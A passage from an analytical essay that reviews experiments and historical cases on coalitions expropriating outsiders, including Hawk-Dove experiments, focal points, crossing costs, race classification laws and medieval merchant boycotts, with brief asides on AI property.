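When two Reds meet, they can't use their tags to tell who should yield. An equal split is the only division in which two agents with the same expectations both get what they demand and neither could safely ask for more. The population can therefore settle into equal shares within each group and unequal shares between them. Young and colleagues stress that such expectations can begin with purely random events, have no justification, and still last a very long time.

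In their model, the agents react only to their own memories and never notice that a dominant class exists. Dessalles, Galam and Phan (2006), in *Emergence in multi-agent systems, part II*, made the agents explicitly aware of a dominant class whenever one emerged. The unequal arrangement could then become stochastically stable, meaning roughly that a population with rare random errors spends nearly all its time there in the long run. A boundary may hold better if people know it exists as well as act on it.

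#### Red and blue cards in Sydney

Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, tried something similar on people. Their 640 participants, mostly students at the University of Sydney, played in 32 sessions of 16 to 26 people. In 24 sessions, each player drew a red or blue card from a pack that an instructor had shuffled in front of everyone. Players then met anonymously in changing pairs and saw only their opponent's colour.

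They played the Hawk–Dove game, in which each player is either aggressive or soft. An aggressive player who meets a soft one earns 2 dollars and the soft one earns nothing. Two soft players earn 1 dollar each, and two aggressive players lose 2 dollars each. Being aggressive earns more on average than being soft if fewer than a third of opponents are aggressive. So if fewer than a third of Blues happen to be aggressive at first, Reds gain by being aggressive towards them, and Blues then learn to be soft.

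In 16 of the colour sessions, people played this game for 32 rounds before moving on to another game. One colour came to dominate in 15 of these sessions, after about 16 rounds on average. Blue dominated nine times and red six, as one would expect if the outcome depended on early accidents.

The second game added a cooperative choice. If both players cooperated they earned 3 dollars each, but a player could get 4 by being aggressive towards a cooperator, who then lost a dollar. By the last 11 rounds, behaviour in the sessions with a dominant colour depended strongly on who met whom:

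- When a player of the dominant colour met one of the other colour, the usual result, in 81% of meetings, was that one was aggressive and the other soft.
- When two players of the disadvantaged colour met, both cooperated 90% of the time.
- When two players of the dominant colour met, both were aggressive 51% of the time and both cooperated only 4% of the time.

The boundary argument requires insiders to get along with each other while they take from outsiders, but here the advantaged players fought one another and the disadvantaged ones cooperated. Over the whole second game, when two advantaged players met, each earned 16 cents on average, compared with about a dollar each when two disadvantaged players met. Overall, the advantaged colour earned only slightly more, 77 cents a round compared with 70.5.

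Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis suggest that players who had grown used to winning felt entitled to more, and expected the same attitude from others of their colour. They also allow that a shared fate may have led the disadvantaged players to think of themselves as a group. Neither explanation has been tested separately. The players had no property to lose and could not form coalitions, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often real insiders would turn on each other. But it does show that people can agree on how to treat the other side and still come into conflict with their own.

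The order of the games made a large difference. When the cooperative choice was available from the start, a dominant colour emerged in only one of eight sessions. When those groups later played Hawk–Dove without it, one emerged in four. People who begin with a fair and profitable way of dealing with everyone seem less inclined to use a boundary, even a plainly visible one. This is another reason to put "leave everyone's property alone" on the list of rivals.

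### When insiders want different boundaries

Schelling expected people to accept a focal point even if it favoured someone else, because failing to agree would be worse. Later experiments have often found otherwise. Isoni and colleagues review a 2008 experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in which two people had to choose the same option, X or Y, without talking. When both options paid each of them $5, 76% chose X, the more prominent letter, and a random pair would have matched 64% of the time. When X gave one player $5.10 and the other $5, and Y did the opposite, the matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% they would have reached by tossing coins.

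The damage was smaller in an experiment that looked more like a division of property. Two players each claimed discs on a table, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. In one version, each disc lay closer to one of the players, which suggested who should have it. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, players obtained about 65% of the available money in this version, compared with 49% when neither disc was closer to anyone. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, closeness hardly helped: players obtained 37% with it and 35% without it.

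Members of a coalition have reason to fear they are next if they disagree about where to stop. If northerners and southerners have together expropriated a religious minority, the southerners want everyone to keep treating religion as the boundary, but northerners who could win without them may start to draw attention to region. People can stop treating even a conspicuous line as the boundary once they have a large stake in a different one.

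Making the focal point more conspicuous can partly restore its influence. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) asked pairs of people to pick the same slice of a pie in which one slice was red and the rest were white. They varied the number of slices from two to eleven, and the red slice stood out more when there were more white ones. In games that paid the two players almost the same amounts, such as £10.10 and £10, the share choosing red rose from 54% with two slices to 77% with eleven. When the red slice paid one player £15 and the other £6, the share rose from 54% to 72%, and the chance that a pair matched rose from 49% to 57%.

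A single odd slice among many identical ones is close to the case that the test of rival boundaries is meant to identify. A clear boundary has a good chance of prevailing among a dozen that nobody can tell apart, but it may have no better than an even chance against a single clear rival.

Salience can also lead people to a worse result. In one of the games, a white slice paid both players £11 while the red one paid both £10. The share of players who chose the better slice fell from 96% with two slices to 73% with eleven, and the chance of a match fell from 93% to 59%. By the same reasoning, a striking boundary could lead some members of a society to divide along it even if all of them would be better off respecting everyone's property.

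In a separate experiment, 98 people who saw pies of all four sizes chose red more often than people who saw only one size, even when the pie had just two slices. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think that participants learned to use the red slice where it was most obvious and then applied the lesson elsewhere. If people learn about boundaries in this way, those who have already divided along a line over schools or jobs may find it easier to divide along the same line over property.

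Most of these experiments label the options people choose between, whereas a group boundary labels the people themselves. Isoni and colleagues conclude that labels on people seem to remain more effective when interests conflict. In one study they review, Holm (2000) told Swedish participants whether their opponent was a man or a woman. Both men and women demanded more when they faced a woman, which helped mixed pairs agree on who would get the larger share. But two women paired together were more likely to clash, because each expected the other to give way. A follow-up with Americans found the effect among women but not among men.

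The colour labels in Sydney remained effective despite a sharp conflict of interest. Isoni and colleagues do not settle why labels on people work better, but suggest that it may be because they identify directly who gets more. The argument for group boundaries is therefore stronger than it would appear from experiments with letters and slices. But it is weaker in coalitions that bargain openly. When players could exchange proposals for 90 seconds, they cared first about leaving no money unclaimed and then about keeping the shares as equal as possible. Labels influenced who got the larger share only when several agreements met both conditions.

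People from different places may also respond differently to the same focal point. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Jackson and Xing (2014) in which participants from India and the United States chose among three coloured options. Indians were more likely than Americans to follow the labels when they drew attention to an option with unequal payoffs, and less likely when they drew attention to the equal one. A boundary that looks obvious to one part of a coalition may therefore have less influence on another, so someone judging it from outside should ask members of each part.

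### A difference that matters in one country only

The border between Malawi and Zambia runs through two peoples, the Chewa and the Tumbuka. Posner (2004), in *The political salience of cultural difference*, used it as a natural experiment because the cultural difference between the two peoples is the same on each side. According to *Africa's Accidental Borders*, the Wilson Quarterly's account of his surveys, people in both countries said that Tumbuka parents expect a large bride price, perhaps seven cows, while Chewa parents are content with a chicken.

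The political meaning of the difference, however, depends on the country. In Malawi, Chewas and Tumbukas are opponents, and the people Posner surveyed there were more likely to add an insult to their descriptions. Tumbukas called Chewas lazy, and Chewas called Tumbukas conceited. In Zambia, the two groups are allies and speak of each other as brethren.

Posner attributes the difference to the groups' size relative to the country. In Malawi, both groups are large enough for a politician to build a national following on one of them. In Zambia, both are small, so a politician gains little by setting one against the other and more by joining them in a larger bloc. The two countries have also had different leaders and parties, so the comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of size. It also concerns votes and alliances rather than seized property. Still, it shows that a cultural difference does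 not become a political boundary just because it is deep or easy to see.

An insider who lists rival boundaries should therefore ask which would be useful to someone, as well as which are visible. The taking itself can change the answer. Suppose a country has 100 people of equal power, of whom 40 are outsiders, 35 are northern insiders and 25 are southern insiders. While the outsiders still have power, the northerners are a minority and need the southerners to win. Once the outsiders have lost their power along with their property, the northerners make up 58% of those who still have power, and they could use the boundary between north and south to take from the southerners.

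A southerner who looked only at existing conflicts would have missed this danger, because nobody had yet had a reason to organise around that line. He would be safer if the 60 insiders came from six regions with ten people each. No region could then win alone, and any four that wanted to expropriate the other two would first have to find something they shared that the other two lacked.

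## Step three: check that members can be sorted and cannot cross

A boundary that everyone recognises is of little use to a coalition if outsiders can easily cross it. They might do so openly, by converting to the favoured religion, or secretly, by hiding where their parents came from. Each person who crosses is one more to share the proceeds with, and if enough people cross, insiders have no reason to take anything. Insiders also have to worry about being mistaken for outsiders, because they would then lose their property even if every member meant to respect the boundary.

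### A contest for a shared resource

In *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict* (2013), Caselli and Coleman built an economic model centred on crossing. Two groups share the income from a resource such as land, minerals or control of the state. The stronger group first decides whether to seize the resource. If it does, each member of the weaker group decides whether to cross into the stronger one. Everyone in the stronger group, including the newcomers, then gets an equal share.

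Seizing the resource wastes a fraction of all income, because repression is expensive and discrimination keeps talented people out of important jobs. A person who crosses into the other group may also have to move away, lose business contacts, pay for forged papers or give up his religion. The model represents these losses as a proportion of his income, and the proportion is higher when the groups differ in ways that are hard to hide or painful to abandon.

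Suppose everyone has the same private income *y*, the resource yields *z* per head of the whole population, and taking wastes a fraction *δ*. If the stronger group ends up as a fraction *n′* of the population, taking pays its original members when

(1 − *δ*)(*y* + *z*/*n′*) > *y* + *z*.

Outsiders keep crossing as long as a share of the resource, *z*/*n′*, is worth more than the cost of crossing, and each new arrival makes the shares smaller. Unless everybody crosses, an insider's share therefore ends up worth no more than the cost of crossing, however valuable the resource is.

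Take 100 people, of whom 60 are insiders. Each has a private income of 10, the resource yields 400 in total, and taking wastes 10% of everything. In peace, everyone has 14. If the insiders take the resource and nobody crosses, each of them has 0.9 × (10 + 400/60) = 15. Taking pays only while fewer than 72 people share the resource, so the outcome depends on the cost of crossing:

| Cost of crossing | People who would share the resource | Insider's income from taking | What the insiders do |
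|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 13.50 | Keep the peace |
| 6 | 67 | 14.40 | Take, and about 7 outsiders cross |
| 7 | 60 | 15.00 | Take, and nobody crosses |

The outcome changes from peace to exploitation where the cost is about 5.56. Nothing else differs between the three rows, so the insiders are equally strong and equally selfish in each.

A more valuable resource can make taking it less attractive. When crossing costs 6, the insiders take the resource only if it yields between 200 and 440. Below 200, the gain doesn't cover the waste. If it yields 500, so many outsiders would cross that each insider would end up with 14.40, compared with 15 in peace. Under the acceptance rule in step one, insiders could accept a greater risk of being next when outsiders were richer, but that rule assumed that nobody could cross.

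Private income is safe in this model, so the model describes exclusion from a shared resource better than confiscation of outsiders' property. Crossing reduces the gains from confiscation more, because people who cross usually keep their property. Suppose the 400 is the property of 40 outsiders, who own 10 each. If 20 of them cross in time, the coalition can take only 200 and must share it among 80 people. Each gets 2.50, compared with 5 if the 400 had come from an oilfield.

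### When the outsiders fight back

In a second version of the model, the weaker group can resist, or can seize the resource itself if the stronger group does nothing. If both sides fight, each keeps part of the resource, but the fighting wastes more income than one-sided exploitation would.

Suppose that open conflict wastes 25% of all income and leaves the 60 with 70% of the resource. If crossing costs 5 in either direction, neither group attacks. The 40 would have only 13.50 each after seizing the resource, because so many of the 60 would join them. The 60 would have only 11 each if they attacked, because the 40 would fight back.

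If crossing costs 7, the 40 would gain by attacking a majority that did not resist, since each would have 15.30 instead of the 14 everyone has in peace. The 60 know this and strike first, because that leaves them with 11 each instead of 9. The 40 fight back, because fighting leaves them with 9.75 each and surrender with 9. A boundary that is hard to cross can therefore leave everyone worse off than in peace, including the people it was supposed to benefit, if neither group can make a binding promise to leave the other alone.

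In the model, when a group boundary is hard enough to cross, the outcome is generally peace if the resource is worth little, exploitation if it is worth more, and open conflict if it is worth more still. If the resource is extremely valuable, peace returns, because too many people from the losing side would cross over to the winning side.

The evidence for the model is only suggestive. Caselli and Coleman say that nobody has systematically measured how hard it is to cross between ethnic groups. They cite research finding that divisions between languages that separated long ago predict conflict, while more recent divisions do not. Older divisions probably make crossing harder, but they may also go with deeper disagreements about policy. Several of their historical examples are circular. For instance, they suggest that Hindus and Muslims in India live in relative peace because crossing between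 the two religions is fairly easy, but they have no independent measure of how easy it is.

### Why coalitions prefer fixed membership

The political scientist James Fearon had already made a similar argument about elections in *Why Ethnic Politics and “Pork” Tend to Go Together* (1999). He asked why so many parties and alliances follow ethnic lines. "Pork" is his term for jobs, contracts and other goods that everyone wants and that a government can divide up. Coalitions that compete for pork want to be just large enough to win, because every extra member reduces the others' shares. They therefore need a way to keep people out after the victory, and party membership can't do this because anybody can join a party.

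Descent works much better because people can rarely change how others classified their parents. Fearon says that even if he learned fluent Armenian and adopted Armenian customs, nobody would call him ethnically Armenian.

He illustrates the argument with a game in which everyone votes for a social label, such as "Democrat" or "professor", and those with the winning label split $10 million. Suppose the winning label has 10,000 members, who would get $1,000 each. If outsiders can acquire the label for $500, people will keep joining until there are 20,000 members and each gets $500. A smaller coalition offers newcomers more, so it needs a higher barrier to keep them out.

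Coalitions may also replace a boundary that has become too easy to cross. Both papers cite an example from the political scientist Donald Horowitz. In seventeenth-century North America, English colonists called themselves Christians and their African slaves heathens. Some slaves then converted, which threatened to make baptism a way out of slavery. After about 1680, "white" and "black" replaced the religious labels.

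Outsiders can share in the proceeds even if they cannot cross into the coalition. When Fearon asked students to play his game, many chose their own sex as the coalition, since sex is hard to change and divides the population nearly in half. But he doubts that such a coalition could succeed in dividing pork, because men and women live in the same households and share income. Hume's observation that women could break up a confederacy of men points to the same weakness.

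Fixed membership keeps newcomers out, but insiders can still divide along a second boundary once the outsiders have gone. In the Indian state of Madras, divisions among Telugu speakers mattered little while they shared the state with a large Tamil population. After Telugu speakers got a separate state in 1953, caste, region and religion quickly became the bases of its politics.

Fearon supports his theory with broad patterns and admits that he does not know how well they would hold up under closer study. Among 81 countries, for example, governments spent a larger share of national income in those with more ethnic groups, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for average income.

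### Crossing the colour line in the United States

Between 1880 and 1940, Americans enforced the boundary between black and white with segregation, marriage laws and lynching. Most states came to follow the "one-drop rule", under which a single African ancestor made a person black. But after generations of mixing, often through the rape of enslaved women, many people who were black under this rule looked white. Some moved away and lived as white, a practice called passing. Estimates of how many passed in a decade range from 0.25% of black males over ten to about 21% of black men and women.

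Dahis, Nix and Qian (2019), in *Choosing Racial Identity in the United States, 1880-1940*, tried to settle the matter by following individual men from one census to the next. They took a tenth of all black males under 55 in each census and searched the next one for men with exactly the same name, the same state of birth and about the right age. They then searched backwards from each man they found, and kept the link only if the two records were each other's only match. They left out women because women usually changed their surnames when they married.

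The method linked 8.6% of the men, and the next census classified 16.6% of those as white. For the whole population, this amounts to about 300,000 men over the six decades. Of the passers the researchers could follow to a third census, 30% were classified as black again. If none of the unlinked men had passed, the rate for all black men would be 1.4% per census interval.

A wrong link can look like passing. Suppose a black man dies between two censuses, and a white man with the same name and age turns up only in the second, perhaps because a clerk misspelt his name in the first. The method may then treat them as one person. *The Fluidity of Race* (Nix and Qian 2015), an earlier paper by two of the researchers, searched in one direction only and found that over 19% of black males had passed at some point in their lives. In the later paper's data, the rate per interval is 26.8% with one-way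 links and 16.6% with two-way links.

Dahis and colleagues point out that only 0.7% of the white men they linked became black, and that almost nobody moved between the Chinese, Japanese and Korean categories. The first check could miss wrong links, because about nine in ten Americans were white and most wrong links therefore lead to a white man. If 7% of links were wrong and fell at random, about 0.7% of white men would seem to become black and about 6% of black men would seem to become white. Wrong links could therefore account for more than a third of the apparent passing.

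The men's later lives don't show whether they passed or were linked to the wrong person, either. Of those who seemed to pass, 88% had moved to another county or state, compared with 39% of the rest, and nearly all who were married had wives the census listed as white. This fits passing, since people who passed had to leave home, and their wives and children had to pass with them or stay behind. But a wrong link would also usually lead to a stranger in another county with a white family. Even the 1.4% is a minimum only if the links are right.

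Exclusion can be profitable even if some people cross the boundary. Family histories show that some black people passed as white, and that many of them lost touch with their relatives as a result. Yet discrimination continued throughout the period. Even if 16.6% of black men and women had passed in a decade, white people would have lost less than a fifth of what they gained by excluding black people.

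### Sorting by sight

A coalition that identifies its members by appearance will make many mistakes. In an experiment that Caselli and Coleman describe, James Habyarimana and colleagues showed Ugandans pictures of other Ugandans and asked them to name each person's ethnic group. Members of the largest group, the Baganda, recognised one another about 70% of the time and mistook others for Baganda about 20% of the time. A Baganda coalition that sorted people this way would shut out about three in ten of its own members. If Baganda were about 45% of the population, as they were in the survey, more than a quarter of the people it let in would be outsiders. Checking names and identity papers and asking neighbours would reduce the errors, but some participants fooled members of other groups when they had a reason to try.

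Sorting is easiest when few people are near the line. This may be why coalitions of the tall against the short are so rare. Most people's heights are close to the average, so any practical cut-off would have large numbers of people just above and below it, and small measurement errors would put many of them on the wrong side.

The United States census had a similar problem with the category "mulatto", for people of both African and European descent. Of the men listed as mulatto in 1910 who were matched to 1920 records, census takers in 1920 listed 26% as mulatto, 54% as black and nearly 20% as white. Some of these changes may reflect mismatched records or men who really did pass as white, but the Census Bureau considered the distinction unreliable. It dropped the category after 1920, and enumerators then had to classify such people as black or white.

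### Rules for ambiguous cases

Colonists in Virginia were unsure whether the child of an English father and an enslaved African mother was slave or free. In 1662, lawmakers gave every child the mother's status, although under English law status normally came from the father. The rule was easy to apply because a child's mother is usually known, while its father may be in doubt. It also served slave owners, who could now father children with enslaved women without losing any property.

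Until 1910, Virginia law classified people as coloured if at least a quarter of their ancestry was black. That year the threshold fell to a sixteenth, so a man with one black great-grandparent could be legally white in 1909 and coloured in 1911 without any change in his ancestry or conduct. The Racial Integrity Act of 1924 then defined a white person as someone with "no trace whatsoever" of non-white ancestry. It made one exception, for people whose only non-white ancestry was American Indian and amounted to a sixteenth or less, which accommodated prominent families who claimed descent from Pocahontas.

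The Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 took citizenship from Jews and banned them from marrying other Germans, so the German government needed to define who was Jewish. A decree that November classified people with three or four Jewish grandparents as Jews. People with two were also Jews if, for example, they belonged to the Jewish religious community or had a Jewish spouse. Others with two, and people with one, were put in an intermediate category, the *Mischlinge*. The regime described the difference as racial, but officials had no biological test. They counted a grandparent as Jewish if he or she had belonged to the religious community. Hitler could also exempt individuals.

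American courts also relied on a person's associations. Alexina Morrison sued to be recognised as white, and according to the historian Ariela Gross, whose account Dahis and colleagues cite, witnesses and jurors gave more weight to her dancing at white balls and mixing with white families than to any rule about ancestry.

Lawmakers wrote all these rules to maintain the boundary in cases it did not settle by itself. A boundary that needs such rules can still be strong. The 1662 rule settled doubtful cases the same way until slavery ended. The later Virginia thresholds should worry an insider more, because lawmakers moved the line twice in fourteen years and both times reclassified people who had been on the safe side. The German decree could put two people with identical ancestry on different sides because of whom they had married. Where officials can revise a definition or grant exemptions,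 an insider's safety depends on those officials as well as on the boundary.

### What to ask about a boundary

An assessor should first find out how much it costs to check which side a person is on, and how often the check is wrong. In the numerical case above, the 60 insiders gained 60 in total when nobody crossed, so checking all 100 people at 0.60 each would use up the whole gain. Errors add to a member's risk of being next. By the acceptance rule in step one, if the outsiders own 1% of all wealth, a check that wrongly excludes one insider in a hundred is enough to make joining not worth the risk.

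It also matters how many mixed cases there are, how much they own and whether there will be more of them. Even if there are hardly any today, marriage, conversion and migration can create them over a generation. Between AIs and humans, mixed cases could include human minds copied onto computers and organisations run by both. What outsiders would have to give up to cross matters too, as does whether a large seizure would make crossing worth that sacrifice.

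Finally, it matters who decides the doubtful cases and what they gain from the decision. An official who keeps part of what he seizes has a reason to find more outsiders. A court that keeps none of the proceeds lacks that reason, but others may be able to rewrite the rule it follows. If the definition of a member has changed before, an insider should find out whether the change narrowed or widened the group and whether anyone like him became an outsider.

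## Step four: compare the gains with the lost trade and the resistance

A coalition may be safe from its own members, agree on its boundary and sort people correctly, and still end up poorer after taking the outsiders' property. To judge whether taking pays, an assessor needs estimates of four things:

- The property itself, minus whatever its owners hide, move abroad or destroy.
- The lost output. Outsiders who have lost their tools, or their reason to work, produce less, and insiders can no longer trade with them on the old terms.
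- The cost of force, including the cost of guarding the outsiders afterwards.
- The reaction of other insiders. Some lose customers and suppliers. Others start to fear for their own property, and either invest less or side with the victims.

Suppose the outsiders own property worth 200, and a quarter of it is lost during the seizure. The insiders have been gaining 6 a year from trade with them, which is worth 120 at an interest rate of 5%. Force costs 20, so the insiders gain 10 overall. But suppose the insiders also produce 40 a year among themselves, and the fear of being next makes them produce 2% less. They then lose another 0.8 a year, worth 16, and the seizure leaves them worse off by 6.

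Market prices, trade records and past wars give some idea of the first three amounts. The fourth is harder to estimate because it depends on what insiders expect of the coalition's leaders and of each other.

### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler faces two groups, A and B, and can take from neither, one or both. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. A group that resists incurs a loss, and resistance defeats the ruler only if both groups join in.

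The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui put numbers on this game for the laboratory. In Cason and Mui (2012), *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order, are:

| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take from nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
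| Take from A | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from B | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler takes from both groups, each ends up with 2, but each could have 7 if they resisted together. Neither wants to resist alone, but they can stop him if they trust each other.

Taking from A alone is much safer for the ruler. A loses 6, half of which is wasted. The ruler keeps 2 and secures B's consent by giving B the remaining 1, a sixth of what A lost. B now has 9 and would have only 7 after a successful revolt, so B does better by standing aside whatever A does. A can see this, so A doesn't resist either.

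If the game is played only once, B has no later round to fear. Weingast was interested in indefinite repetition. Suppose everyone expects the ruler to take from both groups forever once either group has let him take anything. If B stands aside while he takes from A, it gains 2 in this round but gets 2 instead of 8 in every later one. B therefore resists if it values a payoff in the next round at more than a quarter of the same payoff now. A resists for the same reason, and the ruler takes from neither group because he expects both to resist.

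This fear of being next protects A here. But Cason and Mui point out that another outcome is also stable under the same payoffs. If everyone expects the ruler to take from A in every round and never from B, B gets 9 each time and has no reason to resist. The table therefore isn't enough to predict whether an insider will defend an outsider, because that depends on where he expects the taking to stop.

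We can calculate how much B needs to trust the boundary. Suppose B values each round at 90% of the one before, A is ready to resist, and a joint revolt would end the taking for good. Standing aside earns B 2 more than resisting in the current round and 1 more in each later round, which is worth 11 in total. If the ruler turns on B from the next round, B loses 7 a round, which is worth 63 in total. So B stands aside if it thinks the chance of the ruler turning on it is below 11/63, or about 17%. In the pillage games of step one, Clara sided with Ben because she was certain to be the next target.

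Weingast's solution is for citizens to agree on limits to what a ruler may do, for example in a constitution or a pact between rival elites. He applied this to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed things the crown must not do, such as raising money without Parliament's consent. Such a list lets each group predict when the other will resist, although it makes neither group stronger.

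A federation needs the same kind of protection. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) asks what prevents a national government from overwhelming its member states, and argues that a federation's rules last only if officials at every level have an interest in keeping them. Alaska's safety would then depend on whether politicians elsewhere expect breaking the rules to hurt them.

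However, an agreed limit can protect insiders alone. They could agree to resist if the ruler takes from any insider, and to ignore whatever he does to outsiders. That limit can unite them against him just as a universal one can, but it fails if a ruler who has grown rich on the outsiders' property no longer needs the insiders' support. The game leaves out this danger because, in the table, two groups that resist together always win, however often the ruler has taken from one of them before.

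### The game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui's data come from 522 students at Monash University in Australia and Purdue University in the United States, including 144 from an earlier experiment of theirs. Each group of three had one leader and two responders. The instructions avoided words such as "ruler" and "victim". Leaders picked one of four "earnings squares", and responders then chose X or Y.

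In some sessions, the computer formed new groups every round. In others, the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of these arrangements, the two responders could each send the other a private message before deciding. Each message could state only an intended choice, X or Y, and was not binding. The leader knew about the messages but couldn't see them.

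The table gives the results after the first 20 rounds. Resistance succeeded when both responders resisted a leader who had taken from only one of them.

| How long groups stayed together | Successful resistance, no messages | Successful resistance, with messages | Leader took, no messages | Leader took, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| 50 rounds | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |
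| 8 rounds | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| 8 rounds on average | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |

Leaders soon learned to take from one responder at a time. In the first ten rounds, responders defeated 69% of leaders' attempts to take from both of them. After that, over 95% of takings had a single victim. Responders who could readily unite against a threat to both usually failed to do so when one of them profited from the taking.

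A message from the beneficiary, the responder who received a share, made the most difference. Joint resistance almost never happened unless he announced that he would resist. When both responders announced it, they succeeded in 48 to 70% of cases, depending on the treatment. Victims often promised to resist, but anybody would expect that from a victim.

Repeated play helped less than Weingast's reasoning suggests, because if a beneficiary defended the victim in one round, the leader could take from him in the next. In the eight-round groups where leaders mostly kept taking, the beneficiary alone resisted in the first round in nine cases. In eight of those cases, the leader then took from him instead.

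To see how much this threat mattered, Cason and Mui ran sessions in which the responders' labels changed at random every round, so the leader could not tell who had defied him. Beneficiaries resisted 30.2% of the time in these sessions, up from 12.8%, and successful joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

Insiders' fear of being next can therefore help the coalition. Guive expects this fear to hold insiders back, but the beneficiaries in this experiment were most likely to become the next victim if they objected. Abbink and Doğan found no sign of such fear in their mobbing game, which had no leader to punish people who refused to join. An assessor should find out whether someone in the coalition can single out dissenters.

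A sharp boundary that makes it safe for insiders to take part in an expropriation also makes it safer for them to refuse. If a leader really cannot move an insider to the other side, the insider can defend the outsiders without risking his property.

Free conversation seems to help victims more than a choice between two messages. In a later experiment in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), successful resistance rose from 15% with restricted messages to 58% when players could write what they liked. In another experiment, where each player was a group deciding together, Cason and Mui found the same rates of taking and resistance as among individuals.

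These figures give little evidence of how often real insiders would resist. The players had no history with each other, no relatives on the other side and no visible differences that might have helped them predict who would be safe. Each victim also started the next round with a fresh endowment. The direction of the effects carries over better, because the comparisons hold the payoffs fixed. Resistance grew when potential allies could talk privately, and it also grew when the leader could not identify them.

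### Merchants and the cities that could cheat them

Medieval merchants who traded abroad depended on rulers who could rob them or leave them unprotected. Merchants could threaten to stop visiting a city that treated them badly, but Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that this threat was too weak until merchant guilds organised it. A later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model and the historical evidence.

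Consider a city where 10,000 merchants do £1,000,000 of business a year. The city charges them 10% and spends half of that on protecting them, so it keeps £50,000. Trade has reached its most profitable size, and adding or losing one merchant hardly changes the total. Suppose the share of trade lost is the square of the share of merchants who stay away.

The city saves £5 by failing to protect one merchant. If he never returns, it loses a penny's worth of trade a year. If nine friends stay away too, it loses £1 of trade, and its own income falls by 5 pence. The city therefore gains by cheating him, and it can do the same to others as long as it cheats only a few. Word of mouth doesn't deter the city if the number who hear about each case stays in proportion to the number cheated.

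Under a complete boycott, however, cheating even one merchant would cost the city £50,000 in every later year. Cheating all of them would save it at most £50,000, once. So a city that cares enough about the future protects every merchant, including those whose business it could easily do without.

But a boycott also gives merchants a reason to break it. Suppose 9,000 merchants stay away and 1,000 keep trading. Total trade falls to £190,000, or £190 for each remaining merchant, up from £100. The city would now lose about £9 a year by driving one of them away, so they can trust it to treat them well. Deserting therefore becomes more attractive as the boycott becomes more effective. A strike by weaker AIs, which has come up in the debate on AI property, would face the same problem.

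Guilds therefore needed power over their own members. Many controlled retail trade in their home towns and could exclude a merchant who traded with a boycotted city. In 1343, during Genoa's boycott of the Persian city of Tabriz, a Genoese merchant who had fallen ill passed through the city on his way home. His father had to justify this before the board of overseas trade, which acquitted the son because he had carried no merchandise.

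The best evidence for the theory comes from Bruges. In 1280 its foreign merchants moved their trade to another town in protest at their treatment, and after two years the city agreed to better terms. It then kept its word to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans. The German office in Bruges had authority over the German merchants in the city, but not over those at home who might replace them.

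This is mild selective expropriation, with nationality as the boundary. The Italians and Spaniards did not take the treatment of the Germans as a sign that they would be next, or at least they went on trading. The chapter attributes their safety to their ability to organise punishment against the city, which gave them reason to trust that the city would keep to that boundary.

The Germans solved their problem over several decades. In 1284 some German towns boycotted Norway, and when merchants from Bremen refused to take part, the others shut them out of every German trading office. By 1307 the Germans could boycott Bruges without foreign help, and the city kept the agreements that followed. In 1358 Bruges tried to break another boycott by offering privileges to Cologne, a member of the German league known as the Hansa. Cologne refused, and Bruges gave in two years later.

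Economists disagree about how much enforcement a boycott needed. Rulers often had to compensate merchants before trade resumed, as the ruler of Tabriz promised to do in 1344. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, use a formal model to show that demands for compensation could remove merchants' incentive to desert, so they would keep to the boycott without being forced. If they are right, outsiders with a clear claim to repayment may be harder to divide than the first model implies.

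Powerful rulers sometimes encouraged foreign merchants to organise. When rulers could break their promises with little consequence, merchants had less reason to believe them and traded less. A coalition that wants outsiders to keep producing may likewise benefit from giving them some means of retaliation. Doing so also carries a risk, because outsiders can use that strength against others. One such organisation, the Hansa, crushed competing groups of traders once it had secured its own members' rights.

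### Trade that insiders cannot take over

When outsiders contribute something that would be lost if they were gone, insiders have a reason to leave them in peace, even without the threat of a boycott. But trade alone is not enough to protect them. Many trading minorities have suffered violence and lost their property, including the Chinese in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa.

*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) examines which kinds of trade protect a minority. In the model, locals and newcomers can produce, leave town or attack each other. Newcomers have better opportunities elsewhere, so they are easier to drive out. If they sell the same things as the locals, attacking them brings in loot and removes competitors. If they sell something that locals need and cannot make, their departure raises its price, which hurts the locals.

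This protection lasts only if locals cannot seize or copy whatever makes the newcomers useful. A coalition can confiscate land and machines and learn many trades. The newcomers also need a peaceful way to share their gains with locals, because a small group that earns very high profits is tempting to rob, especially in a crisis.

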